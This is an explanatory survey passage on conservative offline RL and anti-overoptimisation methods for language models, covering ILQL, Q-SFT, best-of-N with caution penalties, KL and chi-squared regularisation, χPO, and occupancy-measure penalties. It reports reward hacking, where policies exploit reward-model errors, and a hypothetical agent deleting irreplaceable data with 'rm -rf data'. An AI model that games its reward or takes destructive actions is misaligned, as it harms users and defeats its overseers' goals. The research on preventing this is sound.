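Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on three kinds of data. The Wordle data came from about 215,000 games that people had posted on Twitter. The posts show only the coloured feedback, so the researchers filled in words that fitted it. In the dialogue task, the agent asks questions about a hidden image and loses a point for each turn until a separate model can identify the image well enough. Two variants also subtract 2 for each "yes" or "no" answer, or for each reply that contains phrases such as "can't tell". The third dataset held four million Reddit comments. One reward used an automatic filter to give −10 for a toxic comment, −5 for a moderately toxic one and 0 otherwise. Another gave 10 for a comment with positive upvotes.

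The table compares ILQL with imitation of the whole log, imitation of the log's best-scoring part, and a version of ILQL with τ set to 0.5, which learns average outcomes.

| Task | Imitation | Imitating the best | Average outcomes | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | −2.61 | −2.38 | −2.23 | −2.13 |
| Image questions, standard | −5.25 | −5.07 | −5.14 | −5.22 |
| Image questions, yes/no penalty | −10.85 | −7.48 | −6.19 | −5.69 |
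| Image questions, wider penalty | −15.16 | −9.13 | −7.77 | −6.57 |
| Reddit, toxicity | −3.51 | −0.74 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reddit, upvotes | 4.87 | 7.06 | 6.23 | 9.83 |

ILQL had no advantage on the standard image task, where the recorded questions were already good. Its advantage grew as the reward differed more from what the people in the recorded dialogues had been trying to do. CHAI, adapted to the yes/no task, scored about as well as ILQL but took more than twice as long per dialogue.

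The perfect toxicity score, achieved despite a log full of toxic comments, came from the largest multiplier, β = 32, at which the model's output had almost no variety. Its entropy was 2 nats, about as varied as a choice among seven equally likely comments, compared with 138 nats for the imitation model. At β = 4, the output had an entropy of 151 nats and scored −0.47, so most of the improvement over imitation's −3.51 came without any loss of variety by this measure. Forty-one people rated samples of the comments and marked 4 of 164 as toxic at β = 4, none of 164 at β = 32, and 43 of 159 from the imitation model. When asked which of two sets of comments was more diverse, they chose the β = 4 set in 282 of 289 cases.

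ILQL also worked with unreliable labels. The researchers randomly relabelled every moderately toxic comment as either harmless or highly toxic. ILQL still scored 0.0, while the score from imitating only the comments labelled harmless fell from −0.74 to −1.61. This filtering keeps every toxic comment mislabelled as harmless, whereas ILQL's value estimates average over similar comments.

### How much the penalty contributed

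Snell and colleagues did not report a run that removes only the penalty. They say that in early experiments, generating text from the penalised Q-values alone required careful tuning of α, but any small α below 1 typically worked once they combined the Q-values with the imitation model. Their results for infinite β, where only the Q-values determine the output, allow a partial check.

| Task | α | Q-values alone | With the imitation model |
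|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | 0.0001 | −6.00 | −2.13 |
| Image questions, yes/no penalty | 1.0 | −5.57 | −5.69 |

With almost no penalty, an agent using only the Q-values lost every game of Wordle at all three settings of τ. With the full penalty, it did slightly better than an agent that also used the imitation model. This would be expected if the penalty and the imitation model both keep out untrained tokens. But the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the Wordle network started from random weights and wrote single letters.

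A second comparison kept the penalty but replaced in-sample learning with a maximum over all tokens in the Bellman target, which gives a token-level CQL. On the yes/no task its best scores were −10.08 with α at 0.1, −7.32 with α at 1 and −11.76 with α at 10, while plain imitation scored −10.85. Only α = 1 beat imitation by much, even though the values were combined with the imitation model. So the easy tuning that Snell and colleagues describe depended on in-sample learning as well as on the imitation model. At α = 1, replacing the maximum with the expectile raised the score from −7.32 to −5.57, which is about a third of ILQL's total gain over imitation. Token-level CQL accounted for the other two-thirds, and no run shows how much of that came from the penalty.

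A version of ILQL that scores whole messages and has no penalty reached −5.89, close to the original's score, but it changes both the scoring and the penalty, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either.

### Values inside the model's own probabilities

ILQL has to learn its values in new output layers that start from random weights, so it discards the probabilities that the language model learned in pretraining. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, argued that this is one reason why Q-learning often does worse than plain imitation on large language models. Their method stores the values in the probabilities themselves, using the cross-entropy loss with a weight on each recorded token. The weight is a Bellman target:

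$$w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p_\theta(a' \mid s')}{p(a' \mid s')}$$

Here *p* is again the imitation model's probability, and *p*θ is the probability under the model that Q-SFT trains. Total rewards must lie between 0 and 1, which rescaling can usually ensure. Training moves a share *w* of the probability towards the recorded token and spreads the remaining 1 − *w* evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. A recorded token's final probability is roughly its value times its frequency, so dividing by *p* in the target recovers the value.

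Suppose token A makes up 80% of the record and is worth 0.5, and token B makes up 20% and is worth 1.0. Training gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.2. The other 0.4 is spread over about 50,000 other tokens, at about 0.000008 each, regardless of what they would have earned. Hong and colleagues proved that, for every token whose true value isn't negligible, the learned probability is at most that value and at least that value times the token's frequency in the record. The learned probability is therefore never too high for these tokens, but it can be far too low for a rare one.

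This affects what the model writes, because Q-SFT uses a rule like ILQL's and multiplies the imitation model's probability by the exponential of β*p*θ. With β at 4, B's share falls from 20% to 10%, although B is worth twice as much as A. The division in the target also needs care, since a token with a tiny probability under the imitation model could get a ratio far above 1.

Despite this, Q-SFT did well in Hong and colleagues' tests, which used 100 attempts per task. ALFWorld is a set of simulated household tasks, and the table gives the unweighted average over its six task types.

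| Task | Imitation | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| ALFWorld, success rate | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% |

ILQL was worse than imitation on four of the six ALFWorld task types. On a simulated web shop, Q-SFT scored 0.63, an offline version of ArCHer 0.57 and imitation 0.55. When Hong and colleagues trained larger versions of GPT-2 on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL, which supports their claim that Q-SFT makes better use of pretraining. The chess and Wordle experiments used randomly initialised networks, so Q-SFT's results there do not depend on pretraining. The comparison comes from Q-SFT's developers, though one of them, Levine, also worked on ILQL.

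The more recent *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) drops the conservative penalty. It treats the model's scores as Q-values but measures them relative to the reference model, the model as it was before this training. If every reward is zero, the loss is already at its minimum and training changes nothing, whereas ILQL's penalty would still lower the values of rare tokens. A token that never appears in the data starts with the reference model's score instead of an arbitrary number from a new output layer, so ShiQ has less need of a separate term to keep that token's value low. In multi-turn tests of tool calls on a 7-billion-parameter model, ShiQ earned more reward than two methods that train on pairs of better and worse attempts. Clavier and colleagues warn that ShiQ assumes a reliable reward model and has no safeguard against optimising towards the reward model's mistakes.

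*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) applies token-level values to online training from human feedback. ILQL also remains a standard point of comparison. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as one of two popular offline methods for multi-turn conversations, but gives its loss without the penalty and its rule for generating text without the imitation model. An implementation that followed this description literally would have nothing to suppress the untrained tokens.

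### A destructive command made of common tokens

The token-level penalty lowers the estimated values of tokens that are rare after a given history. A harmful command need not contain any such tokens, so the penalty may not prevent it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a project folder before a new run. The agent's log comes from machine-learning projects. In their clean-up steps, 99% of commands begin with `rm`, which deletes files, and 1% with `mv`, which moves them. Most people delete a folder called either `build` or `data`. The `data` folder usually contains sample files that anyone can download again, but in this user's project it holds the only copy of a year's measurements. The agent considers `rm -rf data`, which deletes the folder without asking for confirmation.

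| Token | Share of the log at this point |
|---|---|
| `rm` | 99% |
| `-rf` | 95% |
| `data` | 40% |

None of these tokens is rare. If the only other choice after `rm -rf` is `build`, and both have earned the same reward, the penalty with α = 1 puts `data` just 0.14 below `build`. The whole command is also common, appearing in about 38% of the clean-ups.

The agent could instead have written `mv data old`, which clears the folder away but keeps the measurements. If `mv` and `rm` received the same reward in the log, the penalty puts the value of `mv` 2.7 below that of `rm`. With β at 4, the agent would begin with `mv` about once in five million attempts. The real effect would be milder because a neural network shares what it learns across histories, and a smaller α would also weaken it. But the penalty would still favour `rm`, which destroys the measurements.

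Labelling bad outcomes provides the missing information. Suppose a program checks each logged session for lost files that have no other copy and gives a reward of −10 when it finds any. If one in ten deletions of `data` lost such files, and nothing in the earlier text shows which, the token `data` has an average value of −1 after `rm -rf`, compared with 0 for `build`. With β at 4, this alone cuts its probability from 40% to about 1%. If the agent has read a note that the measurements have no backup, and the log contains similar notes, the network can learn a value near −10 for those histories without penalising the deletion of sample files.

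Expectile regression also puts most of the penalty on the token that makes the outcome bad. At τ = 0.9, the value of the history ending in `rm -rf` is −0.07, though the average outcome there is −0.4, because the agent can still go on to write `build`. The Reddit experiment gives a real example, in which ILQL valued the last word of two toxic comments, "site" in one and "man" in the other, at 0.3 and 1.0 below the preceding text. Both are ordinary words, so a penalty on rarity would not be expected to lower their values.

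Such a label requires that the harm occurred in the log often enough to learn from and that a check detected it. ILQL's dataset contained four million comments, and a filter could score all of them. Logs of agents deleting irreplaceable files are presumably much smaller, and the check has to identify which files were irreplaceable. For harms that never occurred in the log, the network can only generalise from the ones that did.

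The label does not help `mv` either, unless the reward also gives credit for keeping files. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an action outside the data is uncertain, not necessarily bad. If training pushes its probability close to zero, the model may hardly ever try it again, even in later training that would have shown it to be useful. They propose keeping some probability on such actions when the model can still learn from its own experience. The agent in this example would then try `mv` now and then, which does little harm because a user can move a folder back. But it would also sometimes try unfamiliar commands that nobody can undo.

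## Penalising unfamiliar answers when picking the best of many

*Best-of-N sampling* can improve a language model's answers without further training. The model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. A reward model is a network trained to predict how good an answer is, usually from people's choices between pairs of answers. CHAI chose among its candidate replies in a similar way but scored them with a Q-function.

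As the number of candidates N grows, accuracy often rises for a while and then falls. More candidates mean more chances of a good answer, but picking the highest score favours answers that the reward model overrates. This is the same problem as in the six-action example at the start, and penalising unfamiliar answers is one way to deal with it.

### Why more candidates can make the answer worse

Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly 60% of the time. Another 39.9% of its answers contain ordinary mistakes, and the reward model scores all of these below the correct ones. The last 0.1% are also wrong, but the reward model scores them highest because of some feature, such as a long and confident explanation.

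| Candidates (N) | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 8 | 99.1% |
| 64 | 93.8% |
| 512 | 59.9% |
| 8,192 | 0.03% |

The reward model misjudges one answer in a thousand, and best-of-N selection picks a misjudged answer whenever one is among the N candidates. The chance of drawing at least one is 0.8% with 8 candidates and 40% with 512, so these errors hardly matter when N is small.

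Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare picking the highest-scoring answer to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, as the number of answers N grows, the true quality of the chosen answer either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for this turning point so developers can stop there, but it needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known.

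Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, it is

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on answers the language model normally writes, and *C* measures how rare the ideal answers are. If the ideal policy always gives one answer that the language model writes 1% of the time, *C* is 100. The first term shrinks as N grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second grows because rare answers barely affect the average error, but a larger N makes them more likely to be sampled and picked.

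The best N depends on *C* and ε, which developers usually don't know and which vary between questions. Huang and colleagues proved that even with the best N, the shortfall on some problems is proportional to ε^(2/3), while a better method can make it proportional to ε. Making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller would then make the shortfall 100 times smaller with best-of-N and 1,000 times smaller with the better method.

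The decline also appears in real tests. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied best-of-N to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512.

### Combining several reward models

An early remedy was to train several reward models and penalise answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random seeds, then scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. By its scores, the chosen answers did not get worse under either method with up to 12,500 candidates, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaging the five scores without a penalty did lead to a decline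 with the wrong labels, because one model's large overestimate can still raise the average.

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave them a shared network with a separate output layer for each. But the ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. If all five overrate long answers, they agree and no penalty applies. A 2023 study cited by Yu and colleagues found that ensembles reduce this kind of failure but don't eliminate it.

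### A penalty for unusual answers

Yu and colleagues use a single reward model and measure how unusual each answer is. They take the reward model's internal features after its tenth layer, which are the numbers it computes on the way to a score, and train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce them. The training data are up to 5,000 examples from GSM8K's training questions, with answers written by the language model itself. Nobody has to mark these answers as right or wrong. The predictor becomes accurate on answers like these and less accurate on others, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The adjusted score is

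$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(y) = \hat r(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2$$

where *r̂* is the reward model's score for answer *y*, *T* its internal features, *P* the predictor's guess at them, and λ the strength of the penalty. Researchers had earlier used the same kind of error as a bonus to send exploring agents to unfamiliar places, a method called curiosity. Yu and colleagues subtract it, as pessimistic value iteration does with its own bonus, and call the result *caution*. Computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the reward score.

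The predictor works best when it isn't too powerful. Versions with the same architecture as the reward model reproduced its features with about half the error of simpler versions, but led to lower accuracy at N = 512 (78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a more powerful predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

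They tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with N doubling from 1 to 512. The main reward model was OASST, from the OpenAssistant project. Besides GSM8K, they tested the method without retraining the predictor on 500 harder maths problems (MATH-500) and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives peak accuracy over all values of N, then accuracy at N = 512.

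| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty helped in every case. On GSM8K, adding it to the reward model raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but that figure is relative and appears to compare their method's peak with the reward model's result at N = 512. They also say accuracy rises with N throughout, although their table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

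### When the penalty alone beat the reward model

Yu and colleagues also varied λ on GSM8K. In this test λ is a mixing weight, so 0 uses only the reward model and 1 uses only the penalty. The last column uses features from a randomly initialised network, as in the traditional form of the technique, instead of the reward model's features.

| λ | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 | Accuracy at N = 512, random features |
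|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 | 81.3% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

In the last row, the system ignores the reward model's score and returns the answer whose features the predictor reproduces best. At N = 512, this method was 8.6 points more accurate than choosing by the reward score, although the predictor was trained without information about which answers were correct. The choice still depends on the reward model, because random features performed much worse.

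Much of the penalty's benefit seems to come from formatting. The instructions told the model to put its final number after a row of hash signs. In one example, the reward model gave the highest score among 1,000 answers to a long, wrong calculation about laundry that didn't follow this format. With the penalty, that answer fell to 996th place. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but not all follow the format, and that the penalty alone at least removes the badly formatted ones.

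The 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is further evidence of this. Many of its questions are multiple choice or have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score far more than 1.7%. The reward model was probably choosing answers in a form that the marking program did not accept. Yu and colleagues don't report a run that only discarded answers without the required marker, so their results don't show how much the penalty helps beyond a format check.

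Choosing the most familiar answer also works well when the model is usually right, because its typical answers are then mostly correct. If nine answers in ten contain the same mistake, the most familiar answer is wrong, and the predictor's training data will contain similar mistakes.

The best setting weights familiarity heavily. Yu and colleagues rescaled both scores to the same spread, so if λ is the weight on familiarity in an ordinary weighted average, then at λ = 0.8 one standard deviation of unfamiliarity cancels four of reward. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone did better still. The right λ therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is, and finding that out requires questions with known answers.

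### Limiting the whole distribution

Huang and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which limits how far the distribution of chosen answers can move from what the language model normally writes. They measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence, which also appeared in the analysis of CQL. The ideal rule returns answer *y* with probability

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot\max\left(0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\kappa}\right)$$

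where π_ref is the model's usual probability, κ sets the strength of the limit, and *c* takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm draws N answers to estimate *c*, then accepts or rejects answers at random so that the accepted ones follow this distribution.

Suppose that in the earlier example the correct answers score 0.8, the ordinary mistakes 0.2 and the misjudged answers 1.0. With κ at 0.1, *c* is 0.634. The rule multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.66 and that of misjudged answers by 3.66, and never returns an ordinary mistake. It returns a misjudged answer 0.4% of the time, however many candidates are drawn, whereas ordinary best-of-N returns one 40% of the time at N = 512.

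Now suppose the common answers contain a subtle error and the reward model is right about the rare answer, which is the only correct one. The rule still returns the rare answer only 0.4% of the time. Yu and colleagues argue that the method is too conservative because it penalises unfamiliar answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. This is a fair description of the formula, which multiplies an answer's probability by an amount that depends only on its score. Block is an author of both papers, so the criticism comes partly from one of the method's own authors.

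Experiments by Huang and colleagues show when this caution hurts performance. The table lists the reward models from smallest to largest and gives the improvement over a single answer on GSM8K with 8,192 candidates, as a percentage of the single answer's accuracy.

| Reward model | Llama-3-3B, best-of-N | Llama-3-3B, chi-squared limit | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
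| OASST | −4.4 | 5.2 | −12.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-RM | 11.5 | 14.4 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama-RM | 27.4 | 27.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Armo-RM | 30.5 | 29.7 | 63.7 | 53.2 |

With the weakest reward model, the limit turned a loss into a gain. With the strongest, it made little difference for Llama-3-3B and reduced the improvement for Mistral-7B by about a sixth. Huang and colleagues chose the best κ for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They acknowledge that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well as their method, and that their method may be too conservative when the reward model already scores answers too low. For one GSM8K question they examined, Armo-RM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so a large N did no harm.

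They argue that the method protects against choosing too large an N. They proved that, for any κ and a large enough N, the shortfall stays below a fixed limit however many candidates the system draws, so a developer can use all the available computing power without knowing where accuracy would start to fall. With a suitable κ, no algorithm can guarantee a better limit given only the reward model's average error. They also expect a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades than right or wrong, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this.

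Yu and colleagues reply that reward models' errors follow patterns, such as a preference for long answers, rather than being the worst possible, and that a penalty on each answer can exploit these patterns. In their comparison on GSM8K, caution held up better at large N than the chi-squared limit and two other alternatives, and combining it with any of them was about as stable as using it alone. The comparison does not show whether caution does less harm when the reward model is good, because their experiments relied mainly on OASST, a weak one. Their OASST model is also a different network from the one Huang and colleagues used under the same name, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

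Caution also penalises answers according to how unfamiliar they are, so a good answer is penalised as much as an equally unfamiliar bad one. This penalty is finite, unlike CQL's penalty on an unseen action in a table, so a high enough reward score can outweigh it.

Yu and colleagues' supporting theorem does not address this drawback. It represents answers as points in a space where the reward model is right in the familiar directions and can be wrong in the others, and it shows that the advantage of caution over best-of-N grows at least as fast as √log N. But it also assumes that the true reward depends only on the familiar directions, so an answer's unfamiliar features cannot make it better and ignoring them does no harm.

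### Questions with one right answer

Both papers tested their methods mainly on questions with a single correct final answer that a program can check. Huang and colleagues also ran a small trial on open-ended instructions, but the results were too noisy to show whether their method performed differently from best-of-N. Neither paper measures how often its penalty rejected an unusual answer that was correct, so the accuracy figures combine the errors avoided with the correct answers lost.

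The language models were small, with 3 billion parameters in the caution experiments and at most 7 billion in the experiments on the chi-squared limit. A larger model may make fewer formatting mistakes, leaving fewer for the penalty to correct. The results for Armo-RM suggest that a better reward model would also reduce the benefit.

None of the models used tools, and an answer has no effect until someone reads it, so writing 512 answers and discarding 511 uses only computing time. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks but did not test any. On GSM8K, unfamiliar answers often ignored the instructions, so unfamiliarity was a useful sign of a bad answer.

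## Keeping a language model close to a reference model

Best-of-N sampling only chooses among a language model's answers, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Like best-of-N sampling, this training can favour answers that the reward model overrates. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the same language model before reinforcement learning began. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, described all the leading language models of the time as trained with such a penalty.

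Keeping a language model close to a reference model is conservatism towards a model rather than a dataset. A language model gives almost any text a probability above zero, so answers are more or less likely rather than seen or unseen.

### What the KL penalty does to a rare answer

The standard training objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

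Here *y* is an answer, *r* its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. (In the formula for implicit language Q-learning, β multiplied the values. Here it divides them, so a larger β means more caution.) The solution takes a few lines, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so *r* − β log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

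$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The trained model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, however rare the answer was. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about what a good answer looks like and the reward as evidence that updates it. A high enough reward can therefore make even a very rare answer likely, unless the reference model gave it a probability of exactly zero.

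Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores that answer 1 and every other answer 0. The trained model gives the answer 2% of the time with β at 0.1, and 99.8% of the time with β at 0.05. Training has then found a good answer that the reference model almost never gave, unless the reward model is wrong, in which case the trained model makes the same mistake nearly every time.

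### Two ways to measure the same move

The chi-squared divergence, which sets the size of conservative Q-learning's penalty, is calculated here with π_ref in place of the behaviour policy. It is the sum of π²/π_ref over all answers, minus 1. The table shows the KL and chi-squared divergences that result from making the one-in-a-million answer more common while reducing the probabilities of all the others in proportion. KL is in nats, meaning it uses natural logarithms.

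| New probability of the answer | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 250,000 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

For comparison, raising an answer's probability from 25% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.14 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.33. The KL penalty is therefore about 43 times as large for the rare answer as for the common one, and the chi-squared penalty is about 750,000 times as large.

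The larger chi-squared penalty has a statistical justification. Suppose the reward model is perfect except that it overrates the rare answer by 1. Its root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers is only 0.001, so a test on ordinary answers would hardly detect it. A policy that gives the rare answer half the time has an average error of 0.5, which is 500 times as large. This factor is the square root of the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model, about 250,000. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the chi-squared divergence limits in this way how much accuracy a reward model can lose when the policy changes. They argue that the KL divergence does not track this loss and is too weak to prevent overfitting to the reward model.

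### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, who also led the work on the chi-squared limit for best-of-N, and her colleagues built this idea into direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It can do so because the KL solution also works in reverse: the logarithm of π/π_ref, times β, equals the answer's reward up to a constant. The new method, χPO, replaces that logarithm with

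$$\phi(z) = z + \log z, \qquad z = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This corresponds to penalising the chi-squared and KL divergences together. The chi-squared part provides the caution, and the KL part keeps every probability above zero, which is necessary for the reversal.

When *z* is large, it outweighs the logarithm in this formula, so the probability ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier example, with β at 0.05, the rare answer's probability rises from 1 in a million to about 18 in a million, compared with 99.8% under the KL penalty alone. For the answer to appear half the time, β would have to be about 0.000002, whereas 0.07 would be low enough with the KL penalty alone.

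Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has one familiar answer, two rare ones, and others that are worth nothing. The data happen to contain neither rare answer, so the learner cannot tell which of the two is good and may choose the wrong one. The table shows this for one setting of their example, with 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05.

| Answer | Reference model | True reward | Estimated reward | KL penalty | χPO |
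|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
| Rare, good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Rare, bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Others | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | about 0% | about 0% |

The KL-trained policy earns 0.02 and χPO earns 0.50. A larger β would make the KL policy safer but would also make it give more of the worthless answers. Huang and colleagues proved that DPO fails at every β on a harder version of this problem. They also showed that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the reference model covers the one policy that the learner is meant to match, whereas the amount DPO needs depends on how well the reference model covers every policy that the learner might consider.

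If the guess had been right, the KL policy would have earned 0.98 and χPO still 0.50. If the two rare answers are equally likely to be the good one, both methods average 0.50. In this example, the chi-squared penalty removes the risk of a large loss but also an equal chance of a large gain, so it is worth using only if avoiding the loss matters more than getting the gain.

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model on one task, summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

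| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings for DPO, in the first row, the two methods are within the margin of error. χPO does much better when training lasts too long or the penalty is too weak. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, where χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. χPO's summaries also got worse after four epochs at the higher β. As with best-of-N, the chi-squared penalty mostly protects against badly chosen settings. Huang and colleagues call these evaluations preliminary.

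*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same decline with longer training for DPO and two related methods, at several KL budgets and on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on χPO with a training method that keeps the preference data private and tolerates corrupted labels.

The KL penalty can also be combined with a separate form of pessimism. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, analysed learning from data collected by the reference policy. An algorithm that uses its estimates without pessimism can lose a constant share of the possible reward when β is small and many actions are rare in the data. A version of pessimistic value iteration avoids this loss by giving unseen actions a value of 0, the lowest possible. The policy can still take these actions,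 because the KL solution only multiplies the reference policy's probabilities. The analysis is purely mathematical and covers problems with a finite number of situations and actions.

### Penalising where a policy goes

Both penalties so far compare answers to a single prompt. For an agent that acts many times, comparing its choices one by one can miss a large change in behaviour. A driverless car that takes one wrong exit and then drives normally makes almost the same choices as a human driver, but ends up in a different town.

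Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalise the difference between the *occupancy measures* of the two policies, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. When a model writes one answer to a prompt it did not choose, and the whole answer counts as one action, this is the same as comparing how likely each policy is to give each answer. For an agent, the penalty also covers differences in the situations that its actions lead to.

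Laidlaw and colleagues assume that a designer can't write down the true reward and uses a *proxy* that correlates with it on the reference policy's behaviour. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. The two go together when people drive normally, but they can differ by any amount in situations that normal driving never produces, and training may push a policy towards those situations. They say that a policy has hacked the reward when it scores worse on the true goal than the reference policy does.

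The proxy reward minus a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the learned and reference policies is a proven lower bound on the true improvement. The multiple is proportional to √(1 − c²), where *c* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. This factor is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 for 0.99, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

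They tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and a language model trained on human feedback. Penalising differences in occupancy measures gave better true rewards than penalising differences in action choices in every environment. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version and often scored higher. Their agents could try actions during training, so the problem was a wrong reward, not missing data. In this setting the penalty guards against harm directly, but only because the reference policy already behaves acceptably.

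Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tested the method again and found that it protected only weakly against the worst proxies. They instead trained the policy to do well under the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting penalty also contains the chi-squared divergence, but subtracts the square of the policy's average proxy reward. This makes the penalty narrower, because a policy that shifts each action's frequency in exact proportion to its proxy reward is not penalised, and only other changes are.

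In five simulated environments, their method did better than that of Laidlaw and colleagues under the worst-case reward, which is unsurprising, since they trained for it. Across a range of correlations, its results were also higher on average and steadier. The correlation does not constrain the reward for actions that the reference policy never takes, so the worst-case reward for them can be arbitrarily low, and the guarantee covers only policies that avoid them entirely.

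### When the reference model is only a prediction

Reference models have another weakness that no choice of β removes. People want the agent to behave like somebody they trust, but the reference model only predicts how such people behave. Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful predictor must assign some probability to actions those people would never take, and that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this.

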